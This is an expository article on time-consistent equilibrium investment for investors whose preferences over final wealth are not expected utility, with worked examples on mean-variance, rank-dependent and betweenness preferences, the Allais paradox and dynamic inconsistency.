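# Time-consistent equilibrium investment when preferences over final wealth are not expected utility

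## Preferences over the distribution of final wealth

Time-consistent equilibrium investment is a topic in mathematical finance and decision theory. It concerns an investor who trades until a fixed date and cares only about the probability distribution of her wealth on that date. She ranks these distributions by some rule other than expected utility, the standard rule in economics, which averages the utility of the possible outcomes. The plan she judged best at the start usually no longer looks best to her later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz proposed that such a person might plan around her own future changes of mind. Mathematicians have since modeled this as a game between the investor's successive selves, in which an equilibrium is a strategy that no self gains by leaving. They have found equilibria for investors with mean-variance preferences,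 rank-dependent utility and betweenness preferences. These preferences depart from expected utility in different ways, and the differences appear even in a single gamble, without any trading.

### The market and the conditional law of final wealth

The investor can hold one stock and cash. The stock price S follows the equation

dS = S (μ dt + σ dW),

where μ is the drift (the expected return per year), σ is the volatility, and W is a Brownian motion: a continuous random path whose change over any period of length h has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance h, whatever happened before. Take a drift of 8% and a volatility of 20% a year, cash that earns no interest, and a horizon T of ten years. The ratio θ = μ/σ, here 0.4, is the market price of risk, the expected return that the market offers per unit of volatility. Setting the interest rate to zero costs no generality, as Hu,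 Jin and Zhou (2020), in *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time*, point out; it amounts to measuring wealth in units of the cash account.

Wealth X changes only through gains and losses on the stock, because the investor neither adds money nor takes any out. Liang, Xia and Yuan (2023), in *Dynamic portfolio selection for nonlinear law-dependent preferences*, distinguish two ways of writing this down. If π is the fraction of wealth in the stock, then

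dX = π X (μ dt + σ dW),

and if π is the amount of money in the stock, the factor X drops out:

dX = π (μ dt + σ dW).

Investing a constant fraction of wealth in the stock keeps wealth positive and gives final wealth a lognormal distribution, whereas investing a constant amount gives it a normal distribution, so it can be negative. For someone who starts with 100 and keeps everything in the stock for ten years, final wealth has a median of 182 and a mean of 223, and the chance of finishing with less than 100 is about one in six.

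Those figures describe final wealth as seen from time 0. At a later time t, the conditional law of final wealth is the distribution of X(T) given the stock's movements so far. Suppose that after five years the investor's 100 has become 150. If everything is still in the stock, the conditional law has a median of 202 and a much smaller spread than the original distribution, and by year ten it will be a single point.

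A preference functional g assigns a number to each distribution of final wealth, with higher numbers for better distributions. At every time t the investor applies the same g to the conditional law of X(T), so her preferences stay fixed even as that distribution changes. The set-up ignores spending before T and the path wealth takes, so she is indifferent between strategies that give the same conditional law of X(T). Much of what follows uses the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the investor values as much as a given gamble, because it allows quite different functionals to be compared in units of money.

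### Expected utility and the Merton strategy

Under expected utility, g is E[U(X)], the average of a utility function U over the outcomes. The defining feature of expected utility is linearity in probabilities. If a biased coin selects gamble P with probability λ and gamble Q otherwise, the result is the mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q, and its expected utility is λ times that of P plus (1 − λ) times that of Q.

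Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains that this linearity is equivalent to a condition on choices, the independence axiom. If someone prefers P\* to P, then she must also prefer αP\* + (1 − α)R to αP + (1 − α)R, for every third gamble R and every α above zero. The usual defence of the axiom treats each mixture as a coin toss. With chance 1 − α the coin lands tails, and she gets R whichever mixture she chose. Her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, when it is between P\* and P, so R should not influence it.

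Robert Merton solved the investment problem for expected utility in 1969, and his answer is the benchmark for everything else. Take constant relative risk aversion R, which means U(x) = x^(1−R)/(1−R), or log x when R = 1. With a constant fraction π in the stock, the certainty equivalent of final wealth is

x · exp[(πμ − Rπ²σ²/2) T],

where x is wealth today. The exponent is a parabola in π, with its peak at π = μ/(Rσ²) = θ/(Rσ). With relative risk aversion 2 this is 0.4/(2 × 0.2) = 1: the investor keeps all her wealth in the stock, and 100 today is worth a sure 149 in ten years. Merton showed that no strategy does better, even one that reacts to every movement of the price.

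With constant absolute risk aversion ρ, where U(x) = −exp(−ρx), the calculation is the same except that π is an amount of money. The certainty equivalent is x + (πμ − ρπ²σ²/2) T, and the best amount is θ/(ρσ), or 2 units of money when ρ = 1, regardless of the investor's wealth. Neither answer depends on the time left, so an investor who recomputes her plan in year five gets the same plan.

The best-known evidence against independence is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. The first is between gamble A, 1 million for certain, and gamble B, which pays 5 million with probability 10%, 1 million with 89% and nothing with 1%. The second is between C, which pays 1 million with probability 11% and otherwise nothing, and D, which pays 5 million with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. An expected-utility maximiser prefers A to B exactly when

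0.11 U(1 million) > 0.10 U(5 million) + 0.01 U(0),

and she prefers C to D under exactly the same condition. Yet the most common answers in experiments are A and D.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, gave these answers himself and decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. But Machina reviews three studies in which experimenters showed people written arguments for and against the expected-utility choice, and none found a predominant net swing towards it. The evidence is more limited for investors, because the best-known versions of the problem use hypothetical millions, and in a 2005 experiment by John List and Michael Haigh professional traders departed from expected utility less often than students did. Still, the experiments show that many people's choices are not linear in probabilities, and that explaining the departures as mistakes is harder than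 it once seemed.

### Mean-variance preferences

Harry Markowitz in 1952 and James Tobin in 1958 judged a gamble by its average and its spread. The mean-variance functional is

g = E[X] − (γ/2) Var[X],

with γ > 0 measuring the dislike of variance. The variance contains the square of the mean, (E[X])², and this square makes g nonlinear in probabilities. Without it g would be the expected value of a quadratic utility function.

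We can compare the families using a gamble that pays 50 or 150 with equal probability. Its mean is 100 and its variance is 2,500, so with γ = 0.01 its mean-variance value is 100 − 0.005 × 2,500 = 87.5. This is also its certainty equivalent, since a sure amount has no variance. The Merton investor with relative risk aversion 2 is more cautious and has a certainty equivalent of 75.

### Rank-dependent utility

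Early attempts to make g nonlinear involved distorting the probability of each outcome separately. Under this approach, a person who inflates the chance of each of several small prizes can prefer a gamble that is plainly worse. Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, avoided this by distorting the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, settled questions about the mathematics of his argument with a minor change to the axioms.

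The ingredients are a utility function u and a probability weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. For outcomes x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ the rank-dependent utility is

u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] w(P(X ≥ x₂)) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)] w(P(X ≥ xₙ)).

The value starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which the investor is sure to get at least, and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next, weighted by the distorted probability of doing at least that well. For continuous distributions the sum becomes an integral. Hu and colleagues apply it at each time t to the conditional law of final wealth, which is the form needed for an investor who trades over time. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. If u is linear and w is nonlinear, it is the dual theory that Menahem Yaari published in 1987, so named because value is linear in money and nonlinear in probability, the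 reverse of expected utility.

The weighting function that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.61 for gains.

The weighting function w has an inverse-S shape, concave at first and then convex. A 1% chance of the best prize gets a weight of 5.5%. The worst 1% of a gamble gets even more, nearly 9%, because w(0.99) is only 0.91. The same function therefore captures both a taste for lottery tickets and a fear of plane crashes. It is flatter in the middle, with w(0.5) = 0.42. With linear utility, an even chance of 50 or 150 is worth 50 + 100 × 0.42, or about 92. This is 8 less than the expected value of 100, and the whole discount comes from probability weighting, since the utility function is not curved.

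### Betweenness preferences

Soo Hong Chew in 1983 and Eddie Dekel in 1986 instead weakened the independence axiom to betweenness, which requires only that someone who prefers P to Q rank every mixture of the two strictly between them. Her preference for P over Q then implies nothing about how she ranks mixtures of each with a third gamble, the kind of choice in which Allais's subjects violated independence.

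Dekel proved that a person with betweenness preferences behaves as if she had a utility function that depends on how good the whole gamble is. Akita (2024), in *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences*, gives a short geometric argument. For any fixed level of satisfaction, the gambles at or above that level form a convex set, as do those below it, so a flat surface separates the two. That surface defines a linear function of the probabilities, which is an expected utility valid at that one level. The surface may tilt from one level to another, and the utility function changes with it.

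The value of a gamble therefore appears on both sides of its own definition. Liang, Xia and Zhang (2023), in *Equilibrium stochastic control with implicitly defined objective functions*, write the general case as E[K(X, J)] = 0, where J is the value of the gamble and K falls as J rises. If K splits into a function of X minus a function of J, the definition reduces to expected utility. For investment the most useful form is the one that Liang, Xia and Yuan study:

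E[F(X/g)] = 0,

where F is increasing and concave and F(1) = 0. A sure amount c solves the equation with g = c, so g is a certainty equivalent. Doubling every outcome doubles g, and for this reason economists speak of constant-relative-risk-aversion betweenness preferences. Replacing X/g by X − g gives the counterpart with constant absolute risk aversion, in which adding 10 to every outcome adds 10 to g.

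The choice F(x) = (x^(1−R) − 1)/(1 − R) brings back the expected utility of the Merton investor. Chew's weighted utility is the simplest step beyond it. It divides one average by another,

g = E[u(X) ω(X)] / E[ω(X)],

so that each outcome counts in proportion to its probability times a positive weight ω. (This weight belongs to the outcome, whereas w in rank-dependent utility acts on ranks.) With u(x) = x and ω(x) = 1/√x, bad outcomes weigh more, and the gamble between 50 and 150 is worth the square root of 50 × 150, or 86.6. The same preference fits the implicit equation with F(x) = √x − 1/√x.

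Faruk Gul's disappointment aversion, from 1991, compares each outcome with the value of the gamble itself. An outcome below that value disappoints, and disappointments count 1 + β times as much as pleasant surprises. With linear utility the definition that Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, sets out reduces to

E[(X − g)⁺] = (1 + β) E[(g − X)⁺],

where the superscript plus means that negative values count as zero. For the gamble between 50 and 150 and β = 1, the condition is 150 − g = 2(g − 50), so g = 83.3. In the notation of the implicit equation, F(x) is x − 1 above 1 and (1 + β)(x − 1) below it, a function with a kink at 1.

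According to *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025), the value of a gamble in Gul's model is also the smallest value given by a one-parameter family of rank-dependent utilities with piecewise linear weighting functions. In the example, these functions give the outcome 150 weights between 1/3 and 1/2, and the smallest weight yields 50 + 100/3, again 83.3. The investor behaves as though she chose the most pessimistic weighting in the family for each gamble. Because this weighting varies with the gamble, no single w reproduces her preferences.

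### Dominance, mixing and the probability triangle

The families assign similar values to the same gamble, between 75 and 92, and adjusting any of the parameters could make these values equal. The families differ more fundamentally in how a change to a gamble affects its value.

| Preference | Value of 50 or 150 | Respects stochastic dominance | Mixing two equally good gambles | Indifference curves |
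|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, relative risk aversion 2 | 75 | yes | no effect | straight, parallel |
| Mean-variance, γ = 0.01 | 87.5 | no | never helps | curved |
| Rank-dependent, linear utility, Tversky–Kahneman weighting | 92.1 | yes | helps or hurts | curved |
| Weighted utility, ω(x) = 1/√x | 86.6 | yes | no effect | straight, not parallel |
| Disappointment aversion, linear utility, β = 1 | 83.3 | yes | no effect | straight, not parallel |

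One gamble stochastically dominates another if shifting probability from lower to higher outcomes turns the second into the first. Preferring the dominating gamble is the probabilistic version of preferring more money to less, but mean-variance investors sometimes prefer the dominated one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, repeat an example by Fabio Maccheroni and others in which one gamble pays 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely states and another pays 1, 2, 3 and 5. With γ = 2, the mean-variance score is 1.25 for the first gamble and 0.56 for the second, even though the second pays at least as much in every state.

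The same thing happens in the running example when the prizes are far enough apart. With γ = 0.01 and a lower prize of 50, raising the upper prize makes the gamble more valuable until that prize reaches 250, and less valuable after that. A gamble between 50 and 450 is worth 50, the same as getting 50 for certain. In general, raising an outcome lowers the gamble's value when that outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/γ. A normal distribution always has outcomes above that limit, though their probability is small if the spread is modest.

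*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that, among functionals that are finite for every gamble whose moments are all finite, only the expectation (up to scale) both respects dominance and is additive over independent gambles. The certainty equivalent under constant absolute risk aversion has both properties for bounded gambles, but it is not finite for every gamble with finite moments. Since means and variances are both additive over independent gambles, subtracting any positive multiple of the variance from the mean must violate dominance for some gambles. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) cites a proof by Liu that no conditions on a finite number of moments, even with skewness and higher moments included, can guarantee that one asset dominates another.

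Maccheroni and his co-authors therefore changed the functional so that it in effect cuts off the part of a gamble that lies too far above the mean. Their investor is indifferent between the two four-state prospects because they are the same after the cut. Wang and colleagues restore a strict preference for the better prospect.

Rank-dependent utility respects dominance because u and w are both increasing, so moving probability to higher outcomes can only raise the terms of the sum. Preferences defined by the implicit equation also respect dominance when F is increasing. If Y dominates X, then E[F(Y/g(X))] ≥ E[F(X/g(X))] = 0. E[F(Y/g)] decreases in g and equals zero at g(Y), so g(Y) ≥ g(X). For weighted utility, F is increasing only under a restriction on ω, which ω(x) = 1/√x satisfies when u is linear.

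Mixing two gambles means tossing a coin to decide which one the investor gets, whereas diversifying means holding half of each. The two can have opposite effects. Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, give the example of variance, which diversifying reduces and tossing a coin between distributions increases. For a mean-variance investor, a mixture that gives one gamble with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ is worth the weighted average of their values minus (γ/2) λ(1 − λ) times the squared difference of their means. A coin toss between equally good gambles is therefore never better than either gamble. With γ = 0.01, a sure 87.5 and an even gamble between 50 and 150 are equally good, and an even coin toss between them is worth 87.3.

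A betweenness investor is indifferent to mixing two gambles with the same g, because if both satisfy E[F(X/g)] = 0 for that g, so does any mixture of them. Under rank-dependent utility, the investor's attitude to mixing depends on the weighting function w. Wang and Wu cite a theorem by Peter Wakker for strictly increasing w and linear utility: an investor never gains from mixing exactly when w is convex, the case in which bad outcomes get extra weight throughout. The Tversky–Kahneman function is convex only over part of its range, so the investor's attitude depends on the gamble. An even coin toss between the 50-or-150 gamble and its certainty equivalent of 92.1 is worth only 90.7 to her. A gamble that pays 150 with probability 2% and 50 otherwise has a certainty equivalent of 58.1, but a coin toss between it and a sure 58.1 is worth 58.5. She gains in this case because halving a small probability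 removes less than half of its weight.

A drawing makes these differences visible. Fix three outcomes, say nothing, 1 million and 5 million, and plot each gamble by the probability p₁ of the worst (horizontally) and p₃ of the best (vertically). All gambles over these outcomes fill a triangle, and better ones lie towards the upper left. For expected utility an indifference curve is a straight line with slope

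[U(1 million) − U(0)] / [U(5 million) − U(1 million)],

the same everywhere, so that all the lines are parallel. A steeper slope means more risk aversion. Allais's gambles form a parallelogram in this triangle: the segments from A to B and from C to D both rise by 10 points of p₃ for 1 point of p₁. Choosing A requires an indifference line steeper than 10, and choosing D requires one flatter than 10. The common answers are therefore possible only if the lines are steep near A and flat near C and D. Machina calls this pattern fanning out, and reads it as people becoming more averse to risk as the gambles on offer improve.

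Betweenness keeps the lines straight and lets them tilt. In higher dimensions the lines become flat surfaces, and Lin locates the difference between the two theories entirely in whether these are parallel. For weighted utility the tilt follows a simple pattern, because g is a ratio of two functions that are linear in probabilities. All the indifference lines, when extended, pass through the one point outside the triangle at which both functions vanish. Rank-dependent curves bend, with slope

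[u(1 million) − u(0)] w′(1 − p₁) / ([u(5 million) − u(1 million)] w′(p₃)),

which changes from place to place unless w is a straight line.

Let c be the utility gain from 1 million to 5 million, as a fraction of the gain from nothing to 1 million. Expected utility cannot produce both common answers, because A requires c below 0.1 and D requires c above 0.1. Disappointment aversion with β = 1 produces both for every c between 0.106 and 0.2, and Tversky–Kahneman weighting does so for c between about 0.05 and 0.47. Under that weighting, a fall in probability from 100% to 99% lowers the decision weight by 0.088, whereas a fall from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.009.

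Mean-variance preferences cannot explain Allais's results, because choosing A over B requires γ above about 0.54 per million and choosing D over C requires γ below about 0.36. Their indifference curves grow flatter as the mean rises, so a mean-variance investor becomes more willing to bear risk as her gambles improve, whereas Allais's subjects became less willing. The case for mean-variance preferences has always been that they are simple and easy to compute with, and the Allais experiments don't support them.

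## Why the best plan today stops being best later

Allais's subjects made each choice once, but an investor can revise her plan at every moment until the horizon. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent, or time-inconsistent, if the plan she judges best at one date is no longer best when she judges it at a later date, although nothing unforeseen has happened. Formally, suppose the strategy π\* maximizes g(law of X(T)) at time 0. Her preferences are inconsistent if, at some later time t and in circumstances that had a positive probability of arising, switching to another strategy gives the conditional law of X(T) a higher g than keeping π\* does.

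An investor who changes course is not necessarily inconsistent. A plan is a rule that covers every path the stock might take, so an investor who sells half her shares after a crash, as she had always intended, is following her plan. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* defines consistency as agreement between planned and actual choice in the absence of new information. If the investor learned that the stock's drift was 4% and not 8%, she would have a good reason to replan, and doing so would not be inconsistent. In the market described above, she knows the drift and the volatility from the start, so the only news is the price, and her plan already allows for it.

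The inconsistency here does not come from impatience, because the investor receives everything at one date and has nothing to discount. By contrast, someone choosing between payments at different dates may prefer 100 today to 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. After 30 days she will want to reverse that second choice. Strotz (1955) studied such consumers, who discount the future at a rate that varies with the delay. Liang and Yuan (2021), in *Equilibrium master equations for time-inconsistent problems with distribution dependent rewards*, treat such discounting and dependence on the distribution as separate sources of inconsistency.

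A change of tastes is a different case, because the investor's g is the same at every date. Lotito retells an example by the economist Peter Hammond in which someone would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but would rather abstain than become an addict. Once she has started, she prefers to continue, so her ranking of stopping and continuing has reversed.

### Why linearity protects a plan

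Under expected utility, the value of a plan today is the average of the values it will have later:

E[U(X(T))] = E[ E[U(X(T)) | what is known at t] ].

This is the law of iterated expectations, also called the tower property. Suppose that after five years, in some circumstances, a different continuation had a higher conditional expected utility than the planned one. The investor could have written that continuation into her original plan for those circumstances and left the rest unchanged. That would have raised the average on the right, so the original plan would not have been the best. A best plan under expected utility therefore stays best. Siniscalchi (2011) notes that this requires only Bayesian updating and unchanged attitudes to risk.

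The argument depends on being able to improve one branch without considering the others. Suppose the stock's first five years can lead to two conditional laws of final wealth, P₁ and P₂, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Today's distribution of final wealth is then the mixture λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂. A linear g gives it the value λg(P₁) + (1 − λ)g(P₂), so a better P₁ raises the value by the same amount whatever P₂ is. When g is nonlinear, the gain from changing P₁ depends on P₂. Today's self takes P₂ into account, but if P₁ is the branch that occurs, the year-five self no longer does.

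He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, make the same point about objectives that add a function of expected final wealth to an expected utility. Such an objective is time-consistent if the function is linear and generally inconsistent otherwise. Mean-variance preferences are inconsistent because variance is the sum of two parts, the average of the later conditional variances and the variance of the later conditional mean. Today's self dislikes both, but her later self already knows the conditional mean, so it has no variance for her.

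*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) shows that no nonlinear g avoids time inconsistency. The result covers rules that give each gamble a certainty equivalent, depend only on the gamble's distribution, and rise strictly when outcomes improve. Such a rule is time consistent if replacing a gamble by the certainty equivalents it will have at a later date leaves its value today unchanged. Under mild continuity conditions, the only time-consistent rules are those of the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), the certainty equivalents of expected utility. If adding 10 to every outcome must also add 10 to the value, u has to be exponential or linear.

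### A gamble behind a gate

Two dates are enough to produce the reversal. A gate opens with probability 0.25, and if it stays shut the investor gets nothing. If it opens, she can take 3,000 for certain or a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. In the running example's market, the gate could open if the stock is more than 82.5% above its starting price after five years, which also has probability 0.25. The investor has rank-dependent utility with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, u(x) = x^0.88 and δ = 0.61 in the weighting function given earlier.

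Before she knows whether the gate will open, planning to take the sure amount gives her a 25% chance of 3,000, and planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance of 4,000.

| When she judges | Option | Chance of the prize | Decision weight | Value | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate | 3,000 | 0.25 | 0.291 | 334 | 737 |
| Before the gate | 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.261 | 386 | 868 |
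| After it opens | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,148 | 3,000 |
| After it opens | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.607 | 898 | 2,270 |

She plans to gamble, but when the gate opens she prefers the sure 3,000. At both dates, gambling cuts the chance of a prize by 20%. Before the gate opens, that cut lowers the decision weight by only 10%, but once the gate is open it lowers it by 39%. Since the utility of 3,000 is 78% of the utility of 4,000, the gamble is worth taking when the weight falls by less than 22%. An expected-utility maximizer with the same u would treat the cut as 20% at both dates and gamble each time. With these parameters, the reversal occurs whenever the gate's chance of opening is below about 89%.

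Changing her plan can also cost her money. Suppose that she has planned to gamble, the gate has opened, and someone offers to swap the gamble for the sure 3,000 at a fee of 100. She accepts, because she values the gamble at only 2,270. Seen from the start, she has a one-in-four chance of 2,900 when she could have had a one-in-four chance of 3,000. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, doubts that such exploitation matters much in practice, because competition among the exploiters would push the fee towards zero. If so, her losses would be small, but even a small fee leaves her with a dominated gamble.

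### Ten steps up

Hu and colleagues argue that the best plan changes because decision weights change over time. In their example, the stock moves up or down ten times, with equal probability each time, and only one of the 1,024 possible paths leads to the highest final price. With the Tversky–Kahneman function, the weight on reaching that price changes as follows if the stock keeps rising.

| Up-moves so far | Chance of reaching the top | Decision weight | Weight divided by chance |
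|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 14.6 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10.3% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 25% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| 9 | 50% | 42.1% | 0.8 |

Hu and colleagues describe the weighting as gone by the ninth step, reasoning that anyone can tell a probability of one half from zero. This is not quite right for the Tversky–Kahneman function, which gives a probability of one half a weight of 0.42. The weighting strongly exaggerated the probability at first and now mildly understates it.

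The change in weights changes the investor's plan when she has a decision to make at the last step. Suppose she has linear utility and her final wealth rises with the number of up-moves. If the first nine moves are all up, she can take a small extra bet that wins 1 if the tenth is up and loses 1 if it is down. At time 0, the win raises her best outcome, which has a weight of 0.0143. The loss falls on one of the ten paths with exactly nine up-moves and puts it just below the other nine, where its weight is w(11/1,024) − w(10/1,024), or 0.0030. Winning counts almost five times as much as losing, so she plans to accept. After nine up-moves, the win has a weight of 0.42 and the loss 0.58, so she refuses.

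### From dynamic principles to independence

The usual defence of the independence axiom, in which a coin decides whether the investor gets to choose, tacitly relies on principles about choice over time. Four of them are at work:

- Reduction: only the overall distribution of final outcomes matters, and not the number of stages in which the uncertainty resolves.
- Consequentialism: once part of the uncertainty has resolved, what could have happened but did not is irrelevant.
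- Constancy: the investor applies the same g at every date.
- Dynamic consistency: she carries out the plan that was best at the outset.

Suppose P, Q and R are any gambles with g(P) > g(Q), and a gate opens with probability α. If it opens, the investor chooses between P and Q, and if it stays shut, she gets R. Once the gate is open, under consequentialism she ignores R, and under constancy she compares P with Q using the same g, so she chooses P. By dynamic consistency, planning to choose P must also have been better before the gate opened. By reduction, that plan is the distribution αP + (1 − α)R, and the plan to choose Q is αQ + (1 − α)R. Hence g(αP + (1 − α)R) > g(αQ + (1 − α)R). This is the independence axiom, which together with continuity implies expected utility.

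Hammond developed the general version in the 1980s, for decision trees of any finite size. In the form that Etchart-Vincent takes from *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991), an investor who satisfies reduction and consequentialism is dynamically consistent if and only if she satisfies independence. Hammond regards the principles as demands of rationality. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) requires that behaviour in every finite decision tree be explicable as avoiding consequences the decision maker could have predicted she would regret, and concludes that preferences of the Allais kind are irrational. But the theorem shows only that the principles and a nonlinear g cannot all hold together, and others have given up one or another of the principles.

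Reduction rules out caring about how uncertainty resolves. The economist Uzi Segal dropped it in the early 1990s, and Etchart-Vincent reports that people often violate it in experiments, though dropping it makes calculations in decision trees awkward. Dropping reduction doesn't help an investor who is assumed to care only about the distribution of final wealth.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism. Machina argues that applying it to someone with nonlinear preferences assumes a separability between branches that her preferences lack. She has still borne a risk even if it did not materialise. In his best-known example, a mother has one indivisible gift and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks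 for another. A consequentialist mother would face the same choice as before with the same preferences, so she would have to agree, and agree again after the next toss. Machina's mother refuses because Benjamin has had his chance. By the same reasoning, the investor at the open gate should keep comparing 386 with 334, and gamble.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, find Machina's general objection compelling but suspect that the example of the mother is persuasive because it involves fairness, which has little bearing on an investor's own wealth. In philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if a person's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what she ultimately cares about, her behaviour in dynamic choices cannot show that she is irrational.

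In continuous time, the exact counterpart of rejecting consequentialism is to let the strategy depend on the whole distribution of wealth at time t as seen from the start, as well as on the investor's actual wealth. Liang and Yuan explain that this restores consistency, but they reject it for portfolio choice because an investor observes only her own wealth. She could compute the distribution, though, if she remembers where she started and what strategy she followed. A better objection seems to be that an investor with 150 in year five has little obvious reason to let her next trade depend on the wealth she would have had if the stock had fallen.

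Giving up constancy is not enough to make people keep to their plans, as Howard Raiffa's 1968 version of the Allais problem shows. As Lotito describes it, an urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize, and a white one gives a choice between 1 million for certain and a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11. At 8:55 the subject announces what she will choose if she draws a white ball, and at 9:05, having drawn one, she chooses. If the orange prize is 1 million, her announcement amounts to a choice between Allais's A and B, and if it is nothing, between C and D. Someone with the common answers announces the sure million in the first case and the gamble in the second. If at 9:05 she ignores the orange prize, which she can no longer win, she will choose the same way in both cases and so contradict one of her announcements, whatever her preferences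 are by then.

Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem also leaves expected utility as the only possibility, even though their definition allows the later valuation to differ from today's and to vary with circumstances. The later valuation need only ignore what the gamble would have paid in circumstances that did not arise. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* replaces constancy with the weaker requirement that the decision maker use the same family of models throughout, such as the rank-dependent family, and gives conditions under which she can be both consequentialist and consistent without expected utility. Given the theorem, these conditions must limit the gambles on offer or relax some other assumption. He and Zhou review another approach, which starts from the investor's preferences at time 0 and constructs later preferences under which her original plan remains optimal.

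That leaves dynamic consistency. Hill (2020), writing about gambles with unknown probabilities, argues that the standard formulation is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict with nonexpected utility. Most mathematical papers on equilibrium investment accept the standard formulation and assume that the investor violates it. She keeps reduction, consequentialism and (usually) a constant g, and must decide what to do about plans she will later want to abandon.

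### Whether betweenness is enough

Even betweenness, the mildest of the departures from independence, does not avoid the problem. Suppose an investor with Gul's disappointment aversion, linear utility and β = 1 faces the same choice behind the same gate. Before the gate, she values a 25% chance of 3,000 at 429 and a 20% chance of 4,000 at 444, so she plans to gamble. Once the gate is open, the gamble is worth only 2,667 to her, and she takes the 3,000.

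Betweenness does guarantee a weaker kind of consistency. Gul and Lantto consider people who choose among plans by a single continuous preference that respects stochastic dominance. For such people, betweenness is equivalent to a condition called weak consequentialism. Under this condition, if the gamble that was best at the outset is on offer again later, and everything else on offer then was also available at the outset, choosing that gamble again is optimal. The condition doesn't apply at the open gate, because a sure 3,000 was not available at the outset, when the gate might still have stayed shut. Nor does it apply to an investor whose 100 has grown to 150, because a sure 150 was not among her options at time 0.

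Betweenness is also equivalent to being able to plan for each contingency separately. In Gul and Lantto's example, a commuter has two best plans: to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If driving in the rain and walking in the sun must then be equally good, she can decide what to do in the rain without deciding what to do in the sun.

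Weber (2003), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, arrives at nearly the same class of preferences starting from financial regulation. He requires that a position certain to be acceptable at a later date be acceptable today, and that one certain to be unacceptable later be unacceptable today. Under technical conditions, including that diversification does not increase risk, the measures that meet these requirements give the amount of cash an investor must add to a position to raise its expected utility to a fixed threshold. Apart from the sign, these are betweenness preferences with constant absolute risk aversion.

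Rank-dependent investors fail even this test. Under Tversky–Kahneman weighting, the earlier coin toss between the 50-or-150 gamble and its certainty equivalent of 92.1 is worth only 90.7. The investor would therefore sell the toss for 91 beforehand, even though she will hold something worth 92.1 to her whichever way the coin lands.

Betweenness investors change their plans because their utility function depends on how well off they are. The value g of a plan with final wealth X solves E[F(X/g)] = 0. Let g₀ be the value of the best plan at time 0. No plan has a value above g₀, so the best plan also maximizes E[F(X/g₀)]. If the investor kept F(x/g₀) as her utility function until the horizon, she would be an expected-utility maximizer and would never want to deviate. In year five, however, her prospects have a different value g₅, and she judges them by F(x/g₅). The two functions rank gambles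 identically when F has the power or logarithmic form of the Merton investor, but generally not for other choices of F.

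## Four responses to a plan that will not last

An investor who applies the same nonlinear g at every date, and ignores what might have happened but did not, will eventually want to abandon her first plan. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes three responses, now called naive, precommitted and sophisticated. A naive investor overlooks the problem and replans whenever she likes, a precommitted investor binds herself to the plan she prefers today, and a sophisticated investor chooses only among plans that she will later be willing to carry out. Later writers added a fourth response, changing the preference so that the conflict never arises.

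The gate example from the previous section distinguishes the three investors once we add a decision at the start. Suppose the investor owns a ticket to the gate, and someone offers her a sure 800 for it before she knows whether the gate will open. The ticket is then worth 868 to her if she plans to gamble and 737 if she plans to take the 3,000, but if the gate opens she will prefer the 3,000.

| Investor | Offer of 800 | If the gate opens | Value at the outset of what she gets |
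|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | refuses | takes the 3,000 | 737 |
| Precommitted | refuses | gambles for 4,000 | 868 |
| Sophisticated | accepts | has sold her ticket | 800 |

The naive investor turns down 800 because she expects to gamble, and she ends up with something she values at 737. The sophisticated investor knows that she would take the 3,000, so she sells for 800. A 20% chance of 3,685 is also worth 800 to her, so she would give up to about 315 of the prize for a device that forced her to gamble.

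### Replanning at every moment

Strotz gave the best argument for replanning, although he did not recommend it. The investor has no reason to follow a plan today merely because it was optimal yesterday, and if she now prefers something else, it is rational to do that instead. Replanning also requires no theory of how she will behave later.

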